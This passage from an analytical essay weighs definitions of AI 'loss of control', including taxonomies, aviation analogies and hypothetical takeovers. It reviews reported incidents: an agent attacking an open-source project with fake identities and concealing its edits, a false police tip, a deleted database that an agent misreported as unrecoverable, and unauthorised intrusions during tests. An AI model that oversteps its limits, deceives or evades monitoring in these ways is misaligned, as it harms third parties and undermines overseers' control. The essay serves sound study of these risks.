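The lowest degree, Deviation, covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience but are relatively easy to contain. For example, OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator made a purchase without asking, although its user had told it only to find the cheapest option. The upper limit of Deviation is damage of about $1.4 billion, a score of 62. Stix and colleagues based this limit on a 2011 US government assessment of national risks, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused losses of at least $1 billion, and adjusted the figure for inflation. They do not regard Deviation as loss of control.

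Bounded loss of control covers events that cause great damage and are difficult but possible to contain, perhaps with heavy losses. Eight of the 12 concrete scenarios belong here. In one, by Kalra and Boudreaux, an AI locks administrators out of critical systems, and hospitals and ports nearly stop working. At first, nobody has a clear path to regaining control. People eventually take the systems offline and regain control, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow.

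Strict loss of control covers events that are maximally severe and permanent, where no action at any future time would let society recover. Its boundary is existential catastrophe, and extinction is the clearest case, since nobody would be left to regain control. The other four concrete scenarios belong here, and all are extinctions. Stix and colleagues suggest that there may be so few because extreme scenarios involve too many unknowns to describe clearly, or because such an outcome can happen in only a few ways.

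The taxonomy gives officials a vocabulary for grave events that people can still bring to an end, and most of the concrete scenarios in the review are of this kind. The review is weaker evidence about where the boundaries lie. The least costly scenario exceeds the $1.4 billion threshold more than twenty times over, so the data would fit a threshold of $10 billion just as well. The same US assessment used a threshold of $100 million for earthquakes, floods and attacks on physical infrastructure, which would have put the line far lower. Stix and colleagues say that none of their boundaries is exact. They infer from the absence of smaller scenarios that "loss of control" does not apply to today's minor incidents, but they had selected works on future AI progress and its threats, which are unlikely to discuss incidents as small as a deleted database.

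The share of extinction scenarios is also hard to interpret. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that extinction is unusually easy to price, which may have helped those scenarios pass the final filter. They left out disempowerment because its outcome is too uncertain for their method. If people survived but never regained power, the loss of control would be permanent and could well be an existential catastrophe, but the review includes no such scenario.

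### One estimate for two axes

The graph's main weakness is that it uses each scenario's total economic damage to measure both severity and persistence. Stix and colleagues did this because they found it hard to price persistence separately, as few scenarios include much information about it. All 12 scenarios therefore have equal scores for severity and persistence and lie on a diagonal line, so the graph cannot show a severe event with low persistence or a mild event with high persistence.

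Two hypothetical damage totals show how misleading this can be. If the hour-long missile attack did $20 trillion of damage, it would score 90 for both severity and persistence, even though its operators stopped it by cutting the power. If the software that nobody can remove cost the world $500 million in its first year, it would score 59 on both axes and count as a Deviation, which is supposed to be easy to contain. After ten years at the same annual cost, the total would reach $5 billion and the score would rise to 66, making the software Bounded even though it was no harder to remove.

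Stix and colleagues defend the shortcut with evidence that longer blackouts, heatwaves, recessions and banking crises do more economic damage. This evidence supports comparing two blackouts by length, but not comparing a blackout with a missile attack, where the kind of event matters far more than how long it lasts. They concede that severity and persistence are not always equivalent, but consider them nearly so for the scenarios on the graph. That may be right for extinction, which is extreme on both counts, but the graph provides no way to test it for the other eight scenarios.

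Categories based on the verbal definitions require no arithmetic but leave the same gap. The unremovable software does too little harm to be Bounded or Strict and is too hard to contain to be a Deviation. The missile attack does too much harm to be a Deviation, but nobody found it difficult to contain. The closest example in Stix and colleagues is an AI that escalates a conflict until both sides bomb each other. They call it Bounded because the consequences would in most cases eventually be containable, "or at least geographically constrained". Here "bounded" refers partly to how far the harm spreads, which is a matter of severity.

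Future researchers could measure severity by effects on health or wellbeing, as Stix and colleagues suggest, but they would still need a separate measure of persistence. The obvious candidates are the time until humans can stop the system and the time until they can stop the process it began. For the laboratory accident, these would be a few hours and two years, regardless of the number of deaths.

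Pricing the most extreme cases raises a further objection. Sunstein argues that when people call the loss of a species irreversible, they often mean that the species was unique and that they do not value it on the same scale as money. If so, the same is surely true of humanity. A figure of $550 trillion for extinction gives the scale an endpoint, but it implies that extinction is about 18,000 times as bad as a $30 billion incident, and few people would accept that comparison.

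### "Extremely costly" and "impossible"

Gruetzemacher builds on this work, but the first level of his taxonomy divides losses of control by how hard recovery is. Regaining control is either "extremely costly" or "impossible", terms taken from the 2026 safety report. The division matters in practice because responders need a plan for extremely costly cases, whereas impossible cases can only be prevented.

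The second level divides the extremely costly cases by cause. In an adversarial case, an AI system intentionally undermines human control. In an accidental case, control fails for structural reasons, as when many AI systems interact too fast for people to intervene. The third level gives a response for each kind. Accidental cases call for circuit breakers, automatic cut-offs like those that halt trading when share prices fall too quickly. Adversarial cases call for deliberate escalation, in which authorities keep each measure in place until they have verified that the system is no longer a threat.

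The three severity classes are meant to be independent of the levels. Class 0 incidents do not justify serious restrictions on critical infrastructure, Class 1 incidents do, and Class 2 incidents justify shutting down infrastructure on a large scale. This should allow an incident to be hard to reverse without being especially severe. But the classes depend on what response an incident merits, which depends partly on how hard the system is to stop. The missile attack would probably fall into Class 0 even though millions had died, because the system's operators only needed to cut the power.

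Some milder cases also fit badly with the first level. Gruetzemacher writes that regaining control can be extremely costly in incidents of every class, yet Class 0 includes events that developers can trivially stop without outside help. The grid of accidental scenarios likewise has a cell called "sub-LOC" for cases where a straightforward path to full control remains. The name suggests that these cases fall short of loss of control, and they seem to be included to complete the grid.

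Gruetzemacher's category of impossible cases fills a gap left by Stix and colleagues, who count a loss of control as Strict only if it is maximally severe as well as permanent. Gruetzemacher requires only that regaining control be impossible, so his category also includes losses short of extinction, such as the complete marginalisation of humanity.

| Event | Stix and colleagues | Gruetzemacher |
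|---|---|---|
| Engineers quickly restore a service that an agent deleted | Deviation | Excluded, since recovery is cheap |
| Nobody can ever remove a self-copying nuisance | No category fits | Impossible, with low severity |
| A military AI kills millions, and its operators stop it within an hour | Bounded at most | Excluded, unless the deaths count as a cost of regaining control |
| An AI holds critical infrastructure, and people slowly remove it | Bounded | Extremely costly |
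| People survive but never regain power | Outside the review, arguably Strict | Impossible |
| Humanity becomes extinct | Strict | Impossible |

"Impossible" is still a relative term here, since Gruetzemacher argues that suitable preparation could turn some impossible cases into extremely costly ones. In the medical vocabulary, these losses are relatively irreversible, because the people facing them lack the means to reverse them, as a nineteenth-century doctor lacked a defibrillator. Where an event falls in his taxonomy therefore depends on the society it happens to as well as on the AI. Control of the same system might be impossible to restore in a country that cannot isolate its networks, but extremely costly to restore in one that had prepared a way to isolate them.

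## How recoverable incidents fare under each definition

Since 2025, developers, testers and users have described several cases in which an AI agent acted against their wishes and people later fixed the problem. None was a disaster. The outcomes are known, so any disagreement over whether these cases were losses of control comes from the definitions, not from different forecasts about AI.

### An attack on a real software project

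The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests the abilities of new AI models. In July 2026 it gave seven models a security exercise in which an agent had to find a protected piece of data inside a simulated network. AISI left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, as it normally did in such tests. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of these runs involved the company's own model, Claude Mythos 5. The tenth involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

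In the worst run, Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to a publicly used open-source project, then created fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the change in public, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A maintainer refused the change.

The behaviour began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers, and staff ended every run within an hour of the alert. AISI found no resulting harm in the outside world. The agents had left accounts and other material on GitHub, the site that hosts the project, and later agents had found and reused some of it. AISI and GitHub worked together to remove what remained. AISI concluded that in several cases the attempts had failed only narrowly, and because of a person's vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

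AISI clearly kept the ability to shut the model down. Its ability to direct the model is less clear, because nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. AISI had not thought such an instruction necessary for models with safety training. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the exercise had no legitimate solution, but agents also misbehaved in other runs with the right instructions.

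Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested afterwards what the model would have done with better information. They took the summary of its own work that the model relied on just before the attack, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, and let the model continue in a simulation. With 16 such additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Yet when they asked the model about the situation, it answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, with only about four additions.

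Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that an instruction inside a summary probably carries less weight than one directly from the operator. Still, it is hard to say that people can reliably direct a model if it ignores an order not to attack strangers 12% of the time. Testers also can't establish whether they control a model by asking it what it would do, since this model's answers differed from its actions.

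### A false tip to the police

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* disclosed several kinds of misbehaviour by Claude models on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. The models had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, and worked around restrictions on data and on their own tools. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal impact.

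One of the forms belonged to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic had given a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, the task of inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved murder and used the tip form to say it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. According to Anthropic's report, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions ruled out logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions".

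Nobody noticed the false tip for 72 days. Anthropic found it in its logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of it from Anthropic on 7 October. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that no investigator had received it. It did almost no lasting harm, though the police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour.

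### A deleted database

Stix and colleagues discuss a case from July 2025 in which a coding agent made by Replit wiped the production database of the software investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it to change nothing. Lemkin noticed soon afterwards and described the episode publicly. The agent told him that the data could not be recovered, but a rollback restored it.

Lemkin briefly had reason to think the harm was permanent, but he never had reason to think he had permanently lost control of the agent, because he could have stopped using it at any time.

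### Intrusions that came to light months later

Four further incidents took place in security tests that an outside partner had built for Anthropic. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. In each incident, a Claude model gained unauthorised access to a real third party's systems, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

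Anthropic discovered that its models had compromised real-world systems during testing only because it looked for such incidents. OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents had left a test environment and, over five days, broken into several outside computers to reach the AI company Hugging Face, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 test runs, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). It stopped its security tests on 23 July and identified three incidents the next day, the earliest from April, as Virtualization Review (2026) reported. In August, Anthropic discovered a fourth incident, from January, that it had missed in the review. A much wider scan of roughly 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

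The sessions ended in different ways. One stopped only when the model used up its computing budget, SecurityWeek reported. In another, according to The Decoder, Claude published a software package with hidden code that stole a security company's credentials, and the platform hosting the package eventually took it down. In a third, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 real targets and later stopped on its own. Anthropic stated that Claude did not copy itself elsewhere or deliberately try to escape in any of the three incidents the company had found by July.

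### How the definitions classify them

Stix and colleagues judged the deleted database under the EU's Code themselves. The other verdicts below come from applying each definition's wording to the facts.

| Incident | EU Code | 2026 safety report | Degree in Stix and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on a software project | Yes, if losing one ability is enough | No | Deviation |
| False police tip | Doubtful, since nobody had forbidden forms | No | Deviation |
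| Deleted database | Yes, if losing one ability is enough | No | Deviation |
| Intrusions found months later | Unclear, since nobody was watching | No | Deviation |

The second column depends on how the ambiguous "or" in the Code's definition is read. If people must lose all three abilities, no incident in the table clearly qualifies, because somebody could have ended the run in every case. If losing one is enough, the strongest case is the software project, where there is experimental evidence that people could not reliably direct the model. The police tip is a weaker case because, although a careful person would have known not to invent evidence about a murder, the model broke no explicit rule unless a false tip counts as "destructive".

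Each of the other two columns gives the same answer for all four incidents. This is expected for the 2026 report, because regaining control was easy in every case. It is more of a problem for the degrees in Stix and colleagues, which sort events by the damage they did and so do not separate a near miss from a harmless event. A spam message and a sustained attempt to corrupt public software fall into the same class, since neither came anywhere near $1.4 billion of damage. In a follow-up published in October, AISI (2026) accepted that its test had caused no real-world harm but still called it a serious incident.

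The Code is better suited to near misses because it concerns risks, and a company assessing a risk has to consider what might have happened. Even so, none of these incidents comes near the scale of a systemic risk, and the models in the security tests ran without safeguards that the public versions have.

### When a system stops before anyone knows

The session that ran until it used up its budget is the hardest of these cases to classify. Anthropic could have ended it at any moment had anyone known that the model was inside a real company's systems. Whether Anthropic had "lost the ability" to shut it down depends on what counts as an ability. Anthropic kept the ability if having the means to stop the session is enough, but not if someone must also know there is a reason to use them.

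Chin and colleagues' account of control supports the second view, since it requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting, and here the sensing had failed. The word "reliably" in the Code also supports it, because a shutdown that depends on someone happening to look is not reliable. On this reading, the loss of control lasted as long as the session, and a developer with poor monitoring frequently lacks control of its models, even when they behave well. This may be correct about the developer's position, though it sounds too broad. Monitoring can also fail when it is in place. Järviniemi and colleagues, citing Anthropic's analysis of its own earlier incidents, report that the company's monitor would probably not have flagged what Mythos 5 did in them, because the model's invalid reasoning would have justified its actions.

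The 2026 wording avoids the difficulty by excluding the session on either view, because stopping it is easy once someone notices. But under this wording, it doesn't matter whether anyone knows what the system is doing. A system that did great damage unobserved for a year would fall outside the definition, for the same reason as the police tip, if anyone could have switched it off in a minute.

If a recoverable episode is one that humans later reverse, the episode in which the research model stopped by itself does not qualify, because no human reversed anything. But it makes no sense to call it irrecoverable either. It is more sensible to say that control returns when people can again direct and stop the system, whatever brought this about. Anthropic could direct the research model again as soon as the session ended, but it had gained no new assurance about the next session. Virtualization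 Review reported that one of the older models in the same set of incidents continued its attack after recognising that it had reached real systems, so one model's decision to stop is weak evidence of what another would do.

### Three invented cases

Real incidents have so far been too small to show how the definitions apply to grave events that people recover from, so hypothetical cases are useful. The last column of the table applies a strict test, under which humans have lost control only if they never regain it.

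| Case | EU Code | 2026 safety report | Degree in Stix and colleagues | Strict permanence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems rule for forty years, then humans regain power | Yes | Yes, unless regaining power was cheap | Bounded | No |
| Control returns after a billion deaths | Yes | Depends on how the people died | Bounded | No |
| Humans could regain control but choose not to | No, if they really could | No, unless the cost is what deters them | No clear category | Depends on the meaning of "permanent" |

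#### Forty years

Suppose AI systems run every government from 2040 to 2080, and no human can direct or stop them until an uprising restores human rule. Someone born in 2041 who died in 2079 would have lived their whole life under these systems. Under the strict test, humanity would not have lost control at any time during that life, because it regained control in 2080.

Now imagine a second world that is identical until 2080, when the uprising fails and no later one succeeds. The strict test implies that in 2060 humanity has lost control in the second world but not in the first, even though the two are still the same. This problem goes beyond the uncertainty that Greaves describes. Even someone who knew everything about the world in 2060 might not be able to say whether humans had lost control, because the answer depends on an event twenty years away. Permanence is a property of a whole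 history, so a term that requires it cannot describe the situation people are in at a given time.

The 2026 wording has a milder form of the same problem. If millions of people die in the uprising, regaining control was extremely costly and the case qualifies. But suppose that in 2080 a student discovers a short command that disables all the systems and would have worked from the first day. Regaining control would then have been easy for forty years, so on a literal reading those years do not count as a loss of control, which hardly anyone would accept.

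#### A billion deaths

In one version of this case, an AI system in charge of weapons kills a billion people in a week, and its operators then find a simple way to switch it off. In the other, an AI system occupies the world's power and communications networks and kills nobody directly, but humans can remove it only by shutting those networks down for months, and a billion people die of hunger and lack of medical care.

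In both versions, the death toll is the same and humans regain control. Under the 2026 wording, the second version is plainly a loss of control because people died in the effort to regain it. It is doubtful that the first qualifies, because the deaths came before the recovery and the recovery was easy. The wording is based on how hard it is to regain control, so a catastrophe counts only when it is part of that difficulty.

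Stix and colleagues' degrees class both versions as Bounded, since humanity survives and recovers. Dividing their $550 trillion figure for extinction equally among about 8 billion people puts a billion deaths at roughly $69 trillion. That scores 94 out of 100 on their logarithmic scale, only six points below extinction. The two outcomes fall into different categories only because extinction is permanent.

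Every definition that mentions regaining control implicitly refers to humanity as a continuing group. In that sense, "humans regained control" is true even though the people who died never did.

#### A choice not to return

In the last case, AI systems make all important decisions, and humans know a safe and easy way to take those decisions back but never use it. Taken at face value, this is not a loss of control, because people could still stop the systems, and regaining control would not be costly or impossible, as in the 2026 wording. In medical vocabulary, the condition is permanent, since human rule never returns, but not irreversible. A strict test based on whether control *will* return therefore gives a different answer from one based on whether it *can*.

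The case becomes less clear once it specifies why people choose not to regain control. If they vote every ten years and are content to leave things as they are, they have delegated power and could take it back. If most governments want to switch the systems off but each waits for the others, humanity as a whole fails to act even though every one of them would join in. Whether humanity "could" regain control then depends on whether the word refers to what the governments can do together or what each can do alone. If people hold back because their hospitals and farms would fail without the systems, regaining control was never really easy, and the 2026 wording applies after all.

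In the hardest variant, the AI systems have shaped what people want. Everyone could vote to end the arrangement, but nobody wants to. Chin and colleagues require that an entity can keep setting its own goals, which gives some reason to say that control has been lost. The Code, the 2026 report and the degrees in Stix and colleagues are all based on what people can do about an AI system or its effects, and none has a condition about where people's wishes came from.

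## Arguments for and against requiring permanence

Two people can agree on every fact about an AI catastrophe that killed a billion people before humanity recovered, and still disagree about whether humanity lost control. To settle the disagreement, they need reasons for or against making permanence part of the definition of loss of control. Some of the proposed reasons support only a requirement of near-permanence, under which regaining control must be extremely hard but not necessarily impossible.

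### The case for requiring permanence

#### No second chance

1. People usually make a technology safe by learning from its failures.
2. After an irrecoverable loss of control, nobody could put the lessons to use.
3. This is why losing control of AI is a special concern.
4. A term for a special concern should cover only the cases that have the feature behind it.
5. Therefore "loss of control" should cover only irrecoverable losses.

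Bollinger and colleagues warn that some AI governance relies on learning from experience with deployed systems, whereas loss of control "may not be reversible". They do not conclude that the term should require permanence, and their wording suggests that it does not. The word "may" would be odd if loss of control were permanent by definition.

The fourth step is the hardest to defend. People fear cancer because it can kill, but doctors call a tumour cancer even when it is curable, and an early diagnosis is valuable because the patient may still recover. A defender of permanence can reply that early and late cancers are stages of one disease, while nobody has shown that an agent deleting a database is an early stage of a takeover. That seems a fair objection to the broadest definitions, but it is a much weaker objection to counting a system that seizes a country's power grid and holds it for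 a month, which has a lot in common with one that holds it forever. The lack of a second chance is a good reason to give irrecoverable losses their own name and to work hardest at preventing them, but it doesn't show that recoverable losses aren't losses of control.

#### False alarms

1. A broad definition would apply mostly to minor events.
2. People who often hear an alarming term used for minor events stop taking it seriously.
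3. They would then react too slowly to a grave event.
4. Requiring permanence would keep the minor events out.
5. Therefore the definition should require permanence.

Stix and colleagues worry that "crying wolf" over events that fall short of loss of control could make people dismiss the whole threat as remote and speculative. They present this as a possibility and give no evidence that it has happened. They blame the lack of a clear definition more than the breadth of any existing one, and they propose a scale of degrees that uses a threshold of harm to give minor events a separate name.

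Their remedy points to a gap in the argument, since a threshold for harm would exclude minor events just as well as permanence would. Requiring permanence might even cause more false alarms. An official who announced a permanent loss of control would be predicting that nobody would ever reverse it, so any later recovery would prove the official wrong. A defender could instead require near-permanence, meaning that recovery would be extremely costly. An official could be right about that even if recovery later succeeded, so the worry about false alarms is a decent argument for this weaker requirement.

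The harm from a false alarm also depends on the response it triggers. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic cut-offs for some incidents partly because people can reset them quickly. He considers them generally unsuitable for shutting down critical infrastructure on a large scale, where a false positive would do enormous damage. If declaring a loss of control only led to closer monitoring, fairly frequent false alarms would be acceptable.

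#### Different plans for extreme cases

1. When humans can still regain control, governments need a plan for doing so.
2. When they cannot, no such plan would help, and the only useful work is prevention beforehand.
3. Events that need different plans should have different names.
4. Therefore "loss of control" should cover only the extreme cases.

Gruetzemacher defends his narrow definition on similar grounds, arguing that catastrophic cases should be treated differently and more urgently. He adds that extreme incidents may often be easier to detect and verify than milder ones. For cases where regaining control is impossible, he wants resilience measures, such as hardware that makes autonomous machines reject commands that lack cryptographic authorisation, or physical switches that let people rapidly shut down energy infrastructure.

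However, his definition already includes both reversible and permanent losses. If the term covered only losses that humans cannot reverse, his plans for containing an AI system would not apply to any loss of control. The need for different plans is therefore a reason to divide the term into kinds, as he does. Each kind can have its own name without making permanence a requirement for all of them.

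One could reply by defending only the lower limit of his definition. Developers can handle a small incident themselves, whereas shutting down a national network needs approval from political leaders, so it makes sense to plan for the latter separately. But a plan that starts only when recovery has become extremely costly may start too late. Gruetzemacher describes a "self-exfiltration window", a short period after a capable system has begun to operate independently but before it has built redundant infrastructure. Responders would probably have their best chance then. But because regaining control might still cost fairly little, the event would not yet be a loss of control under a literal reading of his definition.

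### The case against requiring permanence

#### Ordinary and engineering usage

1. A technical term should keep its usual meaning unless there is a good reason to change it.
2. In ordinary speech and in engineering, people can lose control and regain it.
3. AI gives no good reason to change this.
4. Therefore "loss of control over AI" should not require permanence.

Everyday usage supports the second premise. Chin and colleagues describe a truck driver who skids on a wet road, recovers, slows down and arrives safely. Nobody would conclude from the recovery that the driver never lost control.

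Aviation is the most useful engineering comparison because it treats loss of control in flight as a formal category, and such losses are a leading cause of fatal accidents. The standard definition comes from *Aviation Occurrence Categories* (CAST/ICAO, 2017), a scheme for classifying accident and incident reports, written by a government and industry safety team and the UN's aviation agency. The definition sets no condition about recovery. The category covers incidents as well as accidents, which generally differ only in the degree of injury or damage, so an event still counts if the crew regains control and lands unharmed. Stalls, in which the wings lose lift, count as loss of control, and the usage notes allow for a loss that begins with deliberate stall practice.

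The notes also exclude some of the least recoverable events. If a component failure makes an aircraft uncontrollable, investigators record only the component failure. This rule probably exists to sort causes and has little to do with recovery, but it shows that the category does not mean permanent loss of control.

IATA, the airlines' trade association, uses a different definition. Its *Loss of Control In-flight* limits the term to accidents in which the crew could not maintain control, "resulting in an unrecoverable deviation" from the intended path. Aviation, like AI, has a dispute over whether loss of control must be permanent. Bromfield and Landry (2019), in *Loss of Control In Flight (LOC-I)*, object that most definitions treat the event as fatal and unrecoverable, and propose one that explicitly allows for recovery.

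| Definition | Operative words | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| CAST/ICAO | "Loss of aircraft control while, or deviation from intended flightpath, in flight" | No condition |
| IATA | "unrecoverable deviation from the intended flight path" | Must be impossible |
| Bromfield and Landry | Safety is "significantly threatened" | May be possible |

Bromfield and Landry overstate how common the narrow definition is. Of the four existing definitions they compare, only IATA's requires the deviation to be unrecoverable. Their claim that most earlier studies looked only at fatal events is better supported.

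The definition of loss of control may also affect how deadly it appears. The Flight Safety Foundation, citing IATA data for 2012 to 2016, reports 30 loss-of-control accidents with 949 deaths, and says that 90% of accidents of this kind are fatal. Smith and Bromfield (2022), in *General Aviation Loss of Control in Flight Accidents*, used broader criteria for light aircraft in the UK and found that about 83% of 46 events killed nobody. The two figures come from different kinds of flying, so the difference in definitions explains at most part of the gap.

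Critics of the comparison can point out that an aircraft does not try to stop its pilot from recovering. Stix and colleagues similarly note that other industries have not yet had to deal with a system that might itself cause the loss of control. This is a strong reason to expect that people will regain control of AI less often than pilots recover from stalls, but it doesn't follow that "loss of control" should change its meaning. If people did regain control from a hostile AI, it would still be natural to say they had lost it and got it back. However, IATA's definition weakens this argument from usage, because it shows that safety professionals sometimes find the narrow sense useful.

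#### Nobody can observe permanence in time

1. Emergency responders need to recognise a loss of control while it is happening.
2. While it is happening, nobody can observe whether it will be permanent.
3. Responders cannot use a condition as a trigger if they cannot tell whether it holds.
4. Therefore a definition meant for responders should not require permanence.

Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response, and asked governments to agree on a definition and criteria for detection. They also warned that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger, so waiting for certainty could mean responding too late.

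A loss of control may not have an obvious moment of no return. *Engineering a Safer World*, an essay that applies safety scientist Nancy Leveson's book of the same name to AI, describes loss of control as an unfolding process. One safeguard fails, which makes others easier to defeat, and recovery becomes increasingly difficult. The process may include an acute event such as an agent's escape, but it may also include a court ruling or a missed chance to pass a law. Someone looking back might be able to identify the point after which recovery was impossible, but people living through the process would have much less evidence of where that point was.

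One objection is that officials could declare a loss of control when permanence seems likely, just as they order an evacuation before a river floods. But their forecast would have to include the effects of their own response. If they expected the response to work, they would not expect the loss to be permanent, so the definition would give them no grounds to respond. They would have grounds only when they expected the response to fail, and so believed it was useless to begin.

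Officials could avoid this circle by asking whether the loss would be permanent if nobody intervened. That test might work as a trigger, but it would also cover a harmless program that keeps running until someone switches it off. Officials would need to add a condition about harm, and the test would no longer require the loss to actually be permanent.

Near-permanence is easier to use as a criterion than permanence, since experts can sometimes estimate what it would take to regain control. But it can still be hard to verify in time. Gruetzemacher says that a large-scale infrastructure shutdown needs verification with extremely high confidence, and concedes that responders may be unlikely to get it quickly.

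This argument seems to me decisive for emergency plans and reporting duties, but it matters little for forecasts, because someone estimating the chance that humans permanently lose control this century does not have to recognise the event when it happens.

#### Recovery after mass death

1. A term for the gravest AI failures should cover any loss of control that kills millions of people.
2. Humans might later reverse a loss of control that had killed millions.
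3. A permanence requirement would exclude it.
4. Therefore the term should not require permanence.

Someone who cares above all about humanity's long-term future could reject the first premise. If humanity recovers, later generations may still have good lives and choose their own course, which they may not be able to do after an irrecoverable loss. On this view, the two outcomes differ so much in importance that using one name for both makes the difference harder to see, and the word "catastrophe" already covers mass death.

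How "loss of control" is defined can affect who prepares for what. If a government's emergency plan defines the term as permanent, the plan will not cover a runaway system that kills millions before people stop it. Disaster agencies would presumably still treat the injured, but they might have no idea how to deal with the AI. Someone who thinks an irrecoverable loss is far worse can still want the same plan to cover both.

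A modest, recoverable loss of control can also become a disaster because of how people react to it. Chin and colleagues imagine an AI system that monitors a border with a distrusted neighbour and starts making too many errors. The government feels it has lost control of the border and sends in troops while engineers repair the system. The neighbour takes this for aggression, and the two countries drift into a war that neither wanted. Even if the engineers fixed the system in a week, the repair would come too late to prevent the war.

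#### Learning from recovered episodes

1. Humans have never experienced an irrecoverable loss of control over AI, so the evidence from real events comes from episodes that ended.
2. Some of these episodes have the same causes as an irrecoverable loss would have.
3. People are less likely to collect and study them if the definition excludes them.
4. Therefore the definition should include them.

This is the main reason Bromfield and Landry want to redefine the aviation term. After a near miss, investigators have the flight data and can also ask the crew what they saw and did. An Australian study in Bromfield and Landry's review used reports of stall warnings to identify what tends to come before a stall, and found that turbulence, gusts and wind shear had a large effect. Bromfield and Landry used such evidence to list what recovery requires. The crew must recognise the situation, understand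 the state of the aircraft and its automation, and apply the right method, with enough height and control authority left. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, also interpreted the definition broadly when it analysed 65 events from 2009 to 2014, to capture every relevant safety issue.

Episodes that end in recovery could still mislead people about the worst ones if the two have different causes. Even aviation offers some evidence of this. Smith and Bromfield found that insufficient height was a factor in most failed recoveries. In the fatal accidents, however, recovery was much more likely to have failed because the pilot was in a hazardous mental or physical state or had misread the situation. The difference could be greater with AI, because a capable system might avoid open resistance until it expected to succeed. The failures people see and correct would then come disproportionately from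 less capable systems.

Still, Smith and Bromfield could make this comparison only because their data included both fatal and non-fatal events. The claim about collecting evidence may be the weaker part of the argument, since developers could record the same events as "incidents" or "precursors" instead of losses of control and learn just as much. The definition matters most where a legal duty or a budget depends on it.

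### A broad term with named degrees

These arguments are partly compatible, since those for permanence mostly support separating irrecoverable losses from lesser ones, and those against it mostly support counting the lesser ones as losses of control too. A broad term with named degrees, like the scale in Stix and colleagues, could do both. Under the CAST/ICAO scheme, aviation investigators similarly use one category for loss of control and separately classify the event as an accident or an incident. They can also assign the event further categories, such as icing.

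Degrees also help responders. They can declare a loss of control as soon as they cannot direct or stop a system, without knowing whether the loss is permanent, and raise the degree as they learn more. The highest degree would remain a forecast while anyone was still trying to regain control, which is acceptable if no urgent decision has to wait for confirmation.

The compromise is less helpful when writers need a single term for a report, law or news story. For example, Bollinger and colleagues write that the Loss of Control Observatory, a project of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, has documented hundreds of real-world incidents, including AI systems that schemed or deceived people. They also write that they could not validate their detection methods against real-world incidents because nobody has confirmed any. The two statements are compatible if the first refers to early warnings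 and the second to full losses of control. But someone who read only the first would think much more had already gone wrong than someone who read only the second.

Dividing loss of control into degrees leaves open which of them the unqualified term covers. Stix and colleagues present Deviation as the lowest of three degrees of loss of control, but only the two higher degrees have "loss of control" in their names, so other researchers could dispute whether a Deviation should count. If the unqualified term covers every degree, a headline about "loss of control" may exaggerate how bad things are. If it covers only the highest, an emergency planner may overlook recoverable events that would kill millions.

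I think the broad meaning is the better default, because anyone can add "irrecoverable" to it. Under the narrow meaning, "recoverable loss of control" would be a contradiction, and writers would need a new term for events that most people already call loss of control. The broad meaning does require writers to include "irrecoverable" wherever the difference matters, including in headlines and probability estimates. They will sometimes leave it out, and I don't see how any definition could prevent this.

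### Whether failures are certain

Chin and colleagues say that nobody can ever be fully assured that a system will not fail, so they recommend that people both improve control and preserve their ability to set new goals and rebuild their systems after a failure. One could make the stronger claim that failures are certain to happen, and try to set the dispute over permanence aside by saying that the important question is whether people can recover from them.

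Being unable to rule out a failure does not make it certain. No driver can be sure of never having a fatal crash, yet most drivers never have one. Whether a failure is bound to happen eventually depends on how the risk changes over time. If the chance is 1% every year, independent of other years, the chance of at least one failure in a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, and it approaches certainty over longer periods. But if the chance starts at 1% and halves every year, the total chance of failure never exceeds 2%.

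Small failures of control have already happened, but it is unclear whether grave ones will. Stix and colleagues argue that society is highly likely to face a threat of losing control at some point, partly because AI systems could malfunction even if researchers had solved the problem of aligning their goals. This argument is theoretical, and it leaves open whether people could contain the threat.

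A failure's severity matters as well as its recoverability, so people have reason to prevent one that kills millions even if they are sure to recover. When recovery is uncertain, the number of failures matters too. If each serious failure has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being irrecoverable, the chance that at least one is irrecoverable is about 1% after ten failures and about 63% after a thousand. In Chin and colleagues' truck driver example, the skid ended safely but could have ended in a fatal crash, so a driver who skids every week has reason to worry even if every skid so far has ended safely.

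## What decides whether lost control can be regained

The chance of reversing a serious loss of control depends on both the AI systems involved and the society around them. A program that runs on one server and does nothing to protect itself is easy to stop. But one that runs in thousands of places, resists removal and keeps the water supply working may be impossible to stop without terrible harm, or impossible to stop at all.

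### Whether the systems resist

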